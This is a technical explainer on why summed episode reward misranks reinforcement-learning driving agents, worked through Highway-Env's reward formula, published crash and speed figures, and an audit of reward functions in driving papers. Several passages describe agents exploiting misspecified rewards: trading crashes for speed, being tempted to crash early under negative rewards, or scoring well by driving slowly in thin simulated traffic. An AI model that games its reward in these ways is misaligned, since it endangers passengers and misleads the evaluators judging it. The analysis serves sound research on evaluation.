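# Why total episode reward can mislead when reinforcement learning agents are judged on driving

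## Rewards, episodes and what a driving score is meant to measure

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts, observes the result and receives a number rating the step it just took. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects higher numbers. Researchers have used this method to produce agents that drive cars, usually in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody. To compare two agents, they often add up the numbers each one collected during a drive, average the totals over many drives, and call the agent with the higher average the better driver. That average combines speed, time on the road and crashes, so the agent that ranks first can be one that few people would choose to ride with.

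### How an agent drives

A driving simulator advances in short steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the scene, such as a camera image or the positions and speeds of nearby cars. It then chooses an action, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting, or an instruction to change lanes. The simulator moves the traffic forward and returns the new scene and a number, the reward for that step. Researchers write the formula for this number, called the reward function, beforehand. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Penalties for collisions, terms for speed and penalties for straying from the lane centre were among the most common components of the reward functions in those papers.

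The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For each scene, the policy gives either one action or a probability for each possible action. Comparing two drivers means comparing their policies.

An episode is one drive from start to end. The return, or total episode reward, is the sum of the rewards in it:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where T is the number of steps the car drove. Training algorithms usually work with a discounted version, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, in which a factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that lie further off. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 300 steps away for about 5%. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task could go on forever. It is unnecessary when episodes have a fixed maximum length, but practitioners commonly discount anyway, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues note in *Time Limits in Reinforcement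 Learning* (2017). So researchers may well train a driver on one sum and rank it by another. "Return" without qualification means the undiscounted sum.

### Crashes and time limits

Termination is when an episode ends because the car hits something, leaves the road or reaches its destination. Other episodes end because they reach a time limit, whatever the car is doing. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) call this truncation in *Gymnasium*, their paper on a software library that connects agents to simulators. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that without a limit, an agent might wander in circles forever. Delavari and colleagues cite 58 papers that stop the episode at a collision and 41 that limit time or steps. Their examples of time limits range from 8 seconds for crossing an intersection to 300 seconds for completing a route.

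The two endings affect the return differently. Termination means that no further rewards exist, and the usual mathematical treatment, which Towers and colleagues describe, puts the car into a permanent state where every reward is zero. A crash therefore adds whatever penalty the reward function sets and removes the rewards the car would have collected during the rest of the drive. Losing those rewards lowers the return if they would have been positive and raises it if they would have been negative.

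A time limit ends an episode more arbitrarily, since the car could have gone on. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, an agent can learn to cross the line heading straight for a wall, because the episode ends before the crash. If it counts as a time limit instead, the training algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, and the agent learns to drive the last stretch as though the race continued. The undiscounted return in a test includes no such estimate, so a car that would have crashed one step after the limit keeps its full total.

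The length of an episode's time limit can matter as much as the driving. Pardo and colleagues built a small puzzle in which a car sits behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit, and its only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. On each turn the car can wait or overtake. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving it up one slot, while overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it up and a 10% chance of causing a collision. They used the puzzle to show that an agent with access to the remaining time can learn when to risk overtaking.

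The same odds let us compare a driver that always waits with one that always overtakes, if we assume that an overtaking car stays put in the remaining 10% of cases. Without a time limit, the waiting driver reaches the exit every time, for a mean return of 1, while the overtaking driver reaches it in about 35% of drives. With a limit of 12 turns, the waiting driver reaches it in about 7% of drives and the overtaking driver in about 34%. The time limit reverses the ranking even though the drivers and the reward function are unchanged.

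### Three uses of the return

Researchers train driving agents to maximise the return, track it to check that the agents are learning, and rank the trained agents mainly by it. Only this last use is in question here.

When the return is used as a training target, it has to lead the algorithm to a good driver, but it doesn't have to measure good driving accurately. Designers often add shaping rewards, which are small rewards for behaviour they expect to help learning. The return is also the natural thing to plot when checking whether an agent is learning. Pardo and colleagues plotted it against the number of training steps for 19 simulated control tasks to compare versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm). They wanted to know whether one version learned to collect more reward than another, which the return measures directly.

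Total episode reward has to meet a higher standard when it is used to rank trained driving agents. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a driving planner and reports in its abstract that the planner achieved a higher "policy return" than a PPO planner, by 44.7% in emergency cut-ins, 108.2% in emergency braking and 64.4% in everyday cruising. The abstract also reports a 19.2% gain in efficiency but gives no crash figure. A reader can't tell from the return figures how much of the gain came from fewer collisions and how much from speed. The percentages also depend on where the reward function sets its zero. Adding 100 points to every return would turn a rise from 10 to 15, a gain of 50%, into a rise from 110 to 115, a gain of less than 5%.

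Hu and colleagues also use the return in their safeguard, which replaces the current policy only when a cautious lower estimate of the new policy's return exceeds the current policy's. This is a sensible protection against a drop in return, but not against worse driving that the reward function doesn't measure.

Some papers report training results separately from driving results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) gives the final training return, then separately gives the collision rate, average reward and rate of successful merges and exits after training. Readers can see both whether the algorithm learned and how often the trained agent crashed.

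### When the return would be the right headline

A performance metric is the measure by which people judge the finished driver. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out how it relates to reward. Let G(drive) be a score for one complete drive. The metric for a policy is then the expected value of that score over the drives the policy produces:

J(policy) = E[G(drive)]

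We can't observe J directly, but we can estimate it by averaging G over a set of test drives. So far, G could be any numerical score for a drive. If G is 1 for a drive that arrives without a collision and 0 for any other, J is the probability of arriving without a collision. If G is the distance covered, J is the mean distance per drive. If G is the sum of the rewards, which reinforcement learning calls the return, J is the mean return.

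Knox and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the return G calculated from the true reward (the reward before any shaping) should be equivalent to the main evaluation metric. The return is therefore a suitable main score only if the reward function measures exactly what people want from a drive and gives each part the right weight.

A driving score has to reflect many concerns, which is difficult for one formula. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Those with a stake include passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, and the weight each deserves may vary by place. Knox and colleagues found no established method for measuring how well a proposed score matches these interests.

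Any reward function that rewards speed and penalizes collisions sets how much one counts against the other. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, the reward after training for the merging task gives 0.7 points per step for driving at the reference speed, and each collision subtracts as many points as the maximum number of steps in an episode. One crash therefore subtracts more points than a whole drive at the reference speed can add. A designer who cared less about crashes could have chosen a tenth of that penalty, and the formula would have looked just as reasonable.

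One general argument for using reward as a measure is the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of some reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) takes this hypothesis as its starting point. Even if it is true of driving, it implies only that a suitable reward function exists, and the one used in a given paper may not be suitable.

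*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* points out that two reward functions can share the same best policy and still rank the imperfect ones differently. Penalties of 10 and 1,000 points per crash will both put a fast car that never crashes at the top, but they may order the cars below it differently. The drivers that papers compare are imperfect, so a reward function that trains an excellent driver can still be a poor way to compare two mediocre ones.

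In a competition on SMARTS, another driving simulator, the organisers supplied a default reward function but judged entries by a separate performance metric. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that training on the default reward led to poor results on the metric. The paper also notes that because the metric is nonlinear, it doesn't split directly into a sum of rewards for individual steps. Adjusting the weights in an ordinary reward function may therefore not always be enough to close the gap between the reward and the metric.

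### How researchers score driving agents

Delavari and colleagues counted 95 distinct metrics in the papers they reviewed. The following figures are the number of papers cited for each metric in their table of common metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Papers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Average reward per test episode | 54 |
| Success rate | Share of episodes or routes completed without failure | 44 |
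| Collision rate | How often the car collides | 35 |
| Infractions | Counted faults, such as running a red light | 18 |
| Completion time | Time taken to finish the task | 18 |
| Lane deviation | Distance from the lane centre | 14 |
| Route completion | Percentage of the assigned route driven | 12 |
| Average speed | Mean speed of the car | 12 |
| Speed profile | Speed over the course of the drive | 12 |
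| Driving score | Route completion combined with penalties for infractions | 11 |
| Driving distance | Length of road actually driven | 6 |

The review cites more papers for return than for any other metric, although its abstract lists the most common metrics as success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score. Of the 54 papers cited under return, 22 don't appear under success rate, collision rate, infractions, route completion or driving score. These counts cover only the papers the review cites for each metric. Some of the 22 may count crashes under a less common name, and a citation under return doesn't prove that a paper ranked its drivers by it. Still, a sizeable part of this literature seems to use return as the main summary of how well the car drove.

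Newer papers often report total episode reward alongside other measures. *Found-RL* (2026) lists return as a "Comprehensive" metric next to the driving score, and reports speed, route completion and collisions separately. *FAST* (Capurso, Piccoli and Bacciu, 2025) trains racing agents in Highway-Env, a simpler traffic simulator, and reports distance, laps completed and average speed as well as reward.

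Replacing return with a "success rate" doesn't solve the problem, because papers define success differently. In *CORAL* (2026), a drive succeeds if the car comes within 3 metres of the last point on its route. *InDRiVE* (2025) requires the car to arrive within the step limit without colliding, committing a lane violation, driving in the wrong direction or leaving the road. A drive that reaches its destination after crossing one lane line therefore succeeds under *CORAL*'s definition but fails under *InDRiVE*'s. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), success means only that the episode finished without a collision, so a car that drove slowly until the time limit would also succeed. That paper scores average speed separately, from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30.

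Crash counts need the same care. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports the percentage of episodes with a collision, collisions per 1,000 time steps, collisions per kilometre and the speed at impact. These measures can rank the same cars differently. If two cars both crash once per 1,000 steps and one drives twice as fast, the faster car has half as many crashes per kilometre. The comparison therefore depends on whether exposure, the amount of driving over which crashes could have happened, is measured in steps or kilometres.

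Suppose one car is slow and never crashes in testing, and another is fast and sometimes does. Someone choosing between them would want to know how often and how hard the fast car crashes, over how many drives and kilometres, and how much time it saves on the drives that go well. They would also want to know whether the slow car reaches its destination or just avoids crashing until the time limit. Finally, they would have to decide how much saved time would make up for one crash. Test drives can't measure this, and when cars are ranked by return, the person who wrote the reward function has already decided it.

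## A slow car and a fast car in a highway simulator

In the main task of the Highway-Env simulator, an agent drives along a straight highway among other cars. The reward function fits on one line, so a drive's reward can be calculated by hand. The Farama Foundation's documentation page for the task, *Highway*, lists default settings of four lanes, 50 other cars, one decision per second and a 40-second limit, so an episode contains at most 40 decisions. At each decision, the agent can move one lane left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* sets the target speeds for the agent's car at 20, 25 and 30 metres per second (72, 90 and 108 km/h).

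The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* describes choosing a reward function that produces realistic driving as a hard problem that the project leaves alone. The project aimed for the simplest formula from which sensible habits, such as keeping a safe distance, might emerge through learning. Researchers who rank agents by return in Highway-Env are treating that formula as a measure of good driving, which its developers never claimed it was.

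### What each second earns

For each decision the simulator first computes a raw reward:

r = 0.4 × speed term + 0.1 × lane term − 1 (the last part only if the car has crashed)

The speed term rises from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s and stays within those limits. The lane term is 0 in the leftmost lane and 1 in the rightmost. The Farama Foundation's code for the task then rescales the result so that it runs from 0 to 1:

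R = (r + 1) / 1.5

A crash ends the episode. In the right-hand lane, one decision earns the following.

| Car in the right-hand lane | Raw reward | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Driving at 20 m/s | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Driving at 25 m/s | 0.3 | 0.87 |
| Driving at 30 m/s | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Crashing at 30 m/s | −0.5 | 0.33 |

So a car at the lowest speed the agent can choose still collects 73% of the maximum.

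Now put a slow car and a fast car in that lane. The slow one holds 20 m/s for the whole drive, covers 800 m and earns 40 × 0.733 = 29.33. The fast one holds 30 m/s, covers 1,200 m and earns 40. (Drives actually begin at 25 m/s, but both cars reach their chosen speed so quickly that the totals change by less than 0.03.)

If the fast car crashes at decision k, it earns 1 for each of the k − 1 earlier decisions and at most 0.33 for the one in which it crashes, so its return is at most k − 0.67. A crashed car brakes hard (Farama Foundation, *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*), and the main loop computes the reward at the end of each one-second decision (Farama Foundation, *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract*). A car that crashes early in that second may have lost its whole speed term by the end, which lowers the return to k − 0.93. The difference is too small to matter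 below.

If the fast car crashes at decision 28, it scores 27.33 points after about 840 m. The slow car scores 29.33 points after 800 m, so the fast car goes further in less time but scores lower. The crash leaves the fast car 12.67 points below the score for a full drive at 30 m/s. The collision penalty accounts for only 0.67 of those points, and the other 12 are the rewards for the 12 decisions the car never got to make.

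A slightly later crash reverses the ranking. If the fast car crashes at decision 30, it earns 29.33, the same as the slow car, and any later crash earns it more. An agent that crashed at decision 35 in every test drive would average 34.33, five points more than the slow car, which never crashes.

### The break-even crash rate

A real fast agent would crash in some drives and finish others. Suppose it crashes in a share p of its drives, always at decision k. Its mean return is then

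(1 − p) × 40 + p × (k − 0.67)

Setting this equal to the slow car's 29.33 gives the break-even crash rate, the share of crashes at which the two agents tie:

p = 10.67 / (40.67 − k)

| Decision at which the fast car crashes | Break-even crash rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 28 | 84% |
| 30 | 100% |

If the crashes come at different times, k is the average of those times, because the return rises by the same amount with every decision the car survives. When the average is 20 decisions, an agent that crashes in half of its drives still outranks the slow, safe one. An agent that crashes in a quarter of its drives outranks the slow one no matter how early the crashes come.

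A more natural assumption is that the fast car has the same chance of crashing at every decision. The agents then tie on total reward when that chance is about 1.6%, at which point about 48% of the fast car's drives end in a crash.

The break-even crash rate also depends on the time limit. Many researchers save computing time by using highway-fast, a faster variant of Highway-Env with three lanes, 20 other cars and a limit of 30 seconds. The slow car would earn 22 points there and the fast car 30, while a crash at decision 20 would still earn 19.33. The break-even crash rate rises from 52% to 75%, though the reward function and the moment of the crash are the same. It rises because the drive is ten seconds shorter, so a car that crashes misses ten fewer seconds of reward.

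In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that learned to accept more crashes in exchange for more speed. They rebuilt the highway task as HighJax, with the same reward formula, and trained the agent with PPO. During the first million time steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, it was keeping to that lane more often, and its survival rate had reached 0.85. It then learned to speed up and began to crash more. Rachum and colleagues explain that the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties for the extra collisions, so the agent's return rose.

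### The same drives without the rescaling

On the raw scale, the slow car earns 0.1 per decision, or 4 points for the drive. The fast car earns 20 if it finishes. If it crashes at decision 20, it earns 20 × 0.5 − 1 = 9.

Before rescaling, the crashed drive outscores the slow one, 9 to 4. After rescaling, it scores lower, 19.33 to 29.33, even though the cars drove in exactly the same way.

Dividing every reward by 1.5 can't change an order, because it shrinks all the totals by the same proportion. The order flips because the simulator adds 1 before dividing. If a constant c goes onto the reward at every step, the return of an episode with T steps becomes

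(r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = G + cT

where G is the old return. Longer episodes therefore gain more. With c = 1, the slow car gains 40 points and reaches 44, while the crashed car gains 20 and reaches 29. Dividing by 1.5 gives the 29.33 and 19.33 above. The two drives tie at c = 0.25, where each has 14 points.

The same holds for averages over many drives. If agent A's episodes are longer on average than agent B's, adding c to every reward shifts the gap between their mean returns in A's favour by c times the difference in mean length. An agent that crashes less usually has longer episodes here, so a large enough c will give it the higher mean return, however slowly it drives. If the fast car's crashes all happen at decision 20, its mean return equals the slow car's when its crash rate is 16 / (11 + 20c).

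| Constant added to each raw reward | Break-even crash rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the fast car leads even if it always crashes |
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 (Highway-Env's rescaling) | 52% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 8% |

With a very large constant, the return is little more than a count of how long the car lasted.

The constant in Highway-Env's rescaling matters because a crashed car earns a rescaled reward of 0 for each remaining decision in the drive. That corresponds to a raw reward of −1, which is the size of the collision penalty. In raw terms, a car that crashes at decision 20 therefore loses 1 point for the collision and another point for each of the 20 decisions it misses.

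Neither scale penalizes crashes sensibly. On the raw scale, the penalty equals the reward for two seconds of driving at full speed in the right-hand lane. On the rescaled one, most of the loss comes from the driving time the crash cuts off, so it depends on when the crash happens. Compared with finishing the drive, the fast car loses 35.67 points if it crashes at decision 5 but only 0.67 if it crashes at decision 40, even if the two collisions are equally violent.

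### Does shifting the rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

The Farama Foundation justifies the rescaling by saying that the best policy stays the same when rewards are scaled or shifted by a constant. That isn't true in general for tasks like this one, and even if it were, the rescaling could still change the ranking of imperfect agents.

The usual proof starts from the value of an action, written Q(s, a). This is the discounted return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in scene s and chooses the best actions afterwards. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) sketches the argument with the standard equation for this value:

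Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of the best action in the next scene)

If there is always a next scene, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every action by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The best action therefore doesn't change.

The argument fails for a crash because a crash ends the episode. The action that causes it gains only the constant c, while an action after which the car could drive on forever gains 100c when γ = 0.99. A positive constant therefore makes crashing less attractive, and a negative one makes it more attractive. A time limit reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

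*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains when adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy. If all possible continuations from any given scene have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to each of them, and the best policy stays the same. If their lengths can differ, the best policy may change. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. If it gains 1 point per step instead, its best policy is to stay away from the goal, because it stops earning points once it arrives.

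One way to avoid the problem is to treat every episode as the same length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a version of this for rewards learned from human preferences, in which an ended episode continues forever in a final state that earns 0 per step. We could do something similar in Highway-Env by extending the crashed drive to 40 decisions with raw rewards of 0 and then rescaling all 40. Each added decision would earn (0 + 1) / 1.5 = 0.67. The car that crashed at decision 20 would finish with 32.67, ahead of the slow car's 29.33, as it was on the raw scale. The constant added in rescaling can't reverse the order if it also applies to the seconds after a crash, because both cars then receive it the same number of times.

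The documentation's claim would hold for a car that could stay in the right-hand lane at 30 m/s without ever crashing, because it would earn the maximum reward at every decision and be best on both scales. But the other cars drive more slowly, so an agent has to weave between them to hold 30 m/s, and this may carry a risk of crashing that it can't remove.

Suppose that the only choices are to drive safely at 20 m/s or to drive at 30 m/s with a 5% chance of crashing at each decision. The fast policy then crashes in about 87% of drives. On the raw scale it still earns 7.8 points on average against 4 for the slow policy, so driving fast is the best choice. Rescaling reverses this, with 16.8 points for the fast policy and 29.3 for the slow one. The fast policy earns more on the raw scale until the risk reaches about 10% per decision, but after rescaling it earns more only until the risk reaches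 1.6%.

### Why the simulator's authors forbid negative rewards

The Farama Foundation adds that it forbids negative rewards because they may lead an agent to cause a collision. If the agent can't find a way of driving that earns a positive return, a collision stops the losses by ending the episode early.

Subtracting 1 from every raw reward produces this effect with the same two cars. Even the fast car then loses 0.5 points per decision.

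| Drive in the right-hand lane | Return when every raw reward is 1 lower |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s for the full 40 seconds | −36 |
| 30 m/s for the full 40 seconds | −20 |
| 30 m/s, crash at decision 20 | −11 |
| 30 m/s, crash at decision 1 | −1.5 |

The drive that crashes immediately has the highest total reward of these drives. Subtracting anything more than about 0.53 makes an immediate crash score higher than a perfect fast drive.

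The warning about negative rewards is sound, but it contradicts the note's preceding claim that shifting rewards by a constant doesn't change the best policy. If that were always true, negative rewards would be harmless. The two statements are consistent only if the claim about shifting is limited to tasks that never end early.

Keeping rewards above zero guards against only one kind of mistake. An agent has no reason to crash to escape negative rewards, but it still receives reward for every second it stays on the road, however little progress it makes. The rule also doesn't apply to Highway-Env's parking task, where the reward is minus the weighted distance between the car's state and the target, so it is never above zero. The next section examines reward functions from published driving papers, some of which reward crashing more than staying parked.

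### Trained agents and language models on the same road

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* gives measured crash rates and speeds for both kinds of driver in Highway-Env. The paper compares agents trained by reinforcement learning with language models that drive from written instructions.

The trained agents use DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm in which a neural network learns to estimate the value Q of each action. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. At each decision it received four numbers: its own speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes. One agent trained for 20,000 steps and another for 50,000, both on highway-fast with a single random seed, 42. Every agent then drove 100 test drives in each of three environments, with the number of the drive as the seed for the traffic.

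The language models were Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, both small enough to run on a single graphics card. At each decision, a model received the same four numbers as text and replied with the number of an action. Its instructions were to put safety first and to drive at around 30 m/s when that was safe.

On the standard highway task, the agent trained for 20,000 steps finished 63% of its drives without a collision, with a speed score of 0.83, or an average of 28.3 m/s. The agent trained for 50,000 steps finished 89% without a collision, but its speed score was lower, at 0.68, or 26.8 m/s. Gemma3-12B on its own finished 91% without a collision, with a speed score of 0.07, or 20.7 m/s. It never changed lanes in 100 drives, while the two trained agents averaged 9.01 and 4.47 lane changes per drive.

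The researchers also trained DQN agents on a mix of the simulator's reward and a language model's rating of each action. One of these agents, which gave equal weight to the reward and to Gemma3-12B's ratings, had no collisions in 100 drives after 20,000 training steps. Its speed score was 0.35, or 23.5 m/s.

The 89% agent and Gemma3-12B differ by two crashes, which is far too small a difference over 100 drives to show which is safer. The gap between 63% and 89% is much larger, but there was only one training run at each length, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

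### Which agent would have had the highest return?

The paper reports no returns, but we can use its published rates and speeds to estimate how total episode reward would have ranked these drivers. The figures below are illustrative, not results from the experiment. They assume the default 40 decisions, a lane contribution of 0.05 to each raw reward (halfway between the leftmost and rightmost lanes) and crashes that all happen at the same decision.

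For the 63% agent, the raw reward per decision is 0.4 × 0.83 + 0.05 = 0.382, which rescales to 0.921. A complete drive earns 36.85, and a drive with a crash at decision 20 earns 17.76. Weighting these rewards by 63% and 37% gives a mean of 29.8. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Driver | Collision-free rate | Speed score | Rescaled return, crashes at decision 20 | Rescaled return, crashes at decision 10 | Raw return, crashes at decision 20 |
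|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 20,000 steps | 63% | 0.83 | 29.8 | 26.4 | 12.1 |
| DQN, 50,000 steps | 89% | 0.68 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-14B alone | 87% | 0.23 | 28.4 | 27.4 | 5.2 |
| Gemma3-12B alone | 91% | 0.07 | 27.4 | 26.7 | 2.9 |
| DQN with Gemma3-12B's ratings, 20,000 steps | 100% | 0.35 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 7.6 |

If every crash happens at decision 20, the agent that crashed in 37 of 100 drives earns a higher average total reward than Gemma3-12B, which crashed in 9 (29.8 versus 27.4). If every crash happens at decision 10, the agent with more crashes earns less (26.4 versus 26.7). The ranking changes at about decision 11. The paper doesn't say when the crashes happened, so its published figures are consistent with either ranking.

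The hybrid never crashed, yet it ranks second to the agent that crashed in 11 drives, whether those crashes come at decision 10 or 20. It would rank first only if the crashes came, on average, before about decision 5. Someone choosing a car for passengers might well prefer the hybrid, even though it was about 12% slower.

On the raw scale, the 63% and 89% agents score almost the same, at about 12.1 points each. The 63% agent crashed more than three times as often, but driving 1.5 m/s faster made up for nearly all the reward it lost by crashing.

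The assumption about lanes could change the closest results. Gemma3-12B never left its starting lane, which the simulator picks at random, so 0.05 is a reasonable average for it. The trained agents may have spent more time on one side of the road, which could move their returns by about a point either way, enough to reverse the order of 26.4 and 26.7. Using one crash time for every driver is also a guess, since a slow car may crash earlier or later than a fast one.

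Researchers running the simulator don't need to make such guesses, because the Farama Foundation's code returns the reward, its separate terms, the car's speed and whether the car has crashed after every decision. They could report all of these without changing the simulator.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison in the same simulator. It reports the average duration and speed of 500 drives instead of a return. A policy trained for speed lasted 33.6 seconds on average at 29.0 m/s. Another policy switched to a more cautious driver whenever its forecast, plus a margin for error, put the nearest car too close. It lasted 38.7 seconds at 24.2 m/s.

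If we put those averages into Highway-Env's default formula, again with a lane contribution of 0.05, the fast policy earns about 31.6 rescaled points and the switching policy about 31.4, before any deduction for crashes. That deduction is at most 0.67 for each, so the two are nearly tied. On the raw scale, the fast policy leads by about 13.8 points to 8.4. The constant added in rescaling therefore determines whether the policies look equal or far apart, while the reported durations and speeds are the same on any scale.

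Huang and colleagues also let the cars drive at up to 40 m/s, which neither policy had done in training. The fast policy then lasted 19.4 seconds at 35.1 m/s, while the switching policy lasted 37.8 seconds at 23.9 m/s. Reporting duration and speed separately shows that the fast policy went faster but crashed much sooner.

### Why slow cars meet less traffic

The collision-free rate is easier to interpret than a return, but in this simulator it has its own bias towards slow cars. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* points out that when the agent drives slowly, the faster cars pull away, leaving fewer chances to collide. In a picture of one such drive, the other cars are well ahead of the agent's. The paper warns that very cautious driving may exploit a feature of the simulator instead of showing skill.

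This happens because of how the code sets up the traffic. The simulator places the agent's car first and then adds the others one by one, each ahead of the last, so the agent starts at the back. Under the Farama Foundation's rules for creating cars, the others start at 70% to 80% of the speed limit, which is 21 to 24 m/s here, and each keeps its starting speed as its target. With four lanes, successive cars are about 21 m apart along the road, whichever lanes they are in, so the 50 cars stretch over roughly a kilometre.

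A car at 20 m/s is slower than the target speed of every other car. If the others all reach their targets, they pull ahead of it by 1 to 4 metres every second, or 40 to 160 m over the drive. The slow car would pass none of them, and none would come up behind it. A car at 30 m/s gains about 7.5 m on the others every second, or 300 m over the drive, and would pass about 14 cars if it found a way through.

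The simulated traffic is less orderly than this. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, the other cars brake to keep their distance from the car in front and change lanes when that lets them accelerate, so some may fall below their target speed for a while. The agent begins at 25 m/s, faster than all of them, with the nearest car only 18 to 24 m ahead. If that car is in the same lane, the agent has to brake or change lanes quickly. Some of Gemma3-12B's nine crashes may have happened at this point, which would make its return a little lower than in the table above, but the paper doesn't report when they occurred.

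Over the same 40 seconds, the fast car faces many more situations in which it could crash. Both agents started in the same scenes, but they met different amounts of traffic on the way to their collision-free rates of 91% at 20.7 m/s and 89% at 26.8 m/s. Gemma3-12B's record is partly due to having few cars near enough to hit. On a real highway, traffic would also approach a slow car from behind, and the default task never tests how a driver handles that.

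The language models' choices in individual scenes also suggest that they sometimes slowed down unnecessarily. In one scene, the car was travelling at 25 m/s and was 6 seconds from a collision in its current lane. The researchers judged that a person would speed up, but both models chose to do nothing. In another scene, a collision was 1 second away in the current lane and 4 seconds away in the right lane. The researchers judged that a person would most likely move right, but both models braked.

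The results were similar in the merge task, where traffic joins the highway. Gemma3-12B still drove slowly, with a speed score of 0.14, but its collision-free rate fell from 91% on the highway to 75%. Qwen3-14B drove faster, with a speed score of 0.56, and finished only 31% of its drives without a collision. The paper suggests that merging was harder for every kind of agent because the four numbers left out cues such as turn signals and the positions of other cars in their lanes. The missing cues could explain much of Gemma3-12B's drop, so although the merge results show that its 91% rate depended on the road, they don't show how much of that rate was due to thin traffic on the highway.

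## What published reward functions say about crashing

In Highway-Env's raw formula, the penalty for a crash equals the reward for two seconds of fast driving. Researchers who write their own reward functions choose this ratio themselves. Knox and colleagues, who posted the first version of their paper on reward design in April 2021, examined published reward functions by comparing the return for a drive that ends in a crash with the return for leaving the car parked. In most of the reward functions they could check, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher return.

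### How the audit worked

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every one they could find in the top conferences and journals for robotics or machine learning, and added several from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They then picked ten for close study, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

Calculating a return requires details beyond the reward formula, such as the length of a time step. A car that earns 1 point per step earns 10 points a second if steps last 0.1 seconds, but 1 point a second if they last one second. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. The other nine papers' authors supplied the missing details by correspondence. A collision appears to be impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine reward functions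 to test.

For each of the nine, the auditors estimated the undiscounted return of three drives: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives just as well but crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking spot. They assumed that, before any crash, a moving car earns the highest possible reward and incurs no avoidable penalties. Where a paper gave too little information to estimate the route's length, they used 1 km.

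### A crash halfway against a parked car

The preference test uses pairs of drives that people find easy to compare. If everyone concerned agrees that one drive is worse than another, the worse drive should have the lower return. A single pair in the wrong order shows that the reward function is flawed, and the flaw is serious if people feel strongly about that pair. Knox and colleagues assume that everyone concerned would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive certain to end in a collision.

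The simplest calculation comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA. Its reward at each step is

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

where Δ means the change since the previous step. Here d is the distance covered along the route in metres, v is the speed in km/h, and c is collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms, s and o, are the shares of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the other lane. The drive is 1 km long at 60 km/h, and the crash wrecks the car and pushes it fully into the other lane.

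| Term | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed gained | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Collision damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Sidewalk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The collision subtracts about 2 points, nearly all of them for leaving the lane. The penalty for damage equals that for losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Any car that travels more than about two metres before crashing therefore outscores one that stays parked. The collision would have to subtract 503 points for the halfway crash to tie with parking. A different damage scale wouldn't fix this either, since damage would have to reach about 25 million units to cancel the other 501 points.

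Seven of the nine reward functions put the crash ahead. Their scales differ, so the numbers mean something only within a row.

| Task in the audited paper | Crash halfway | Parked | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, from CARLA's first paper | 501 | 0 | Crash |
| City driving from camera images | 16,900 | 0 | Crash |
| City driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | Crash |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | Crash |
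| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | Crash |
| Highway with overtaking | 674 | 0 | Crash |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | Crash |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | Parked |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | Parked |

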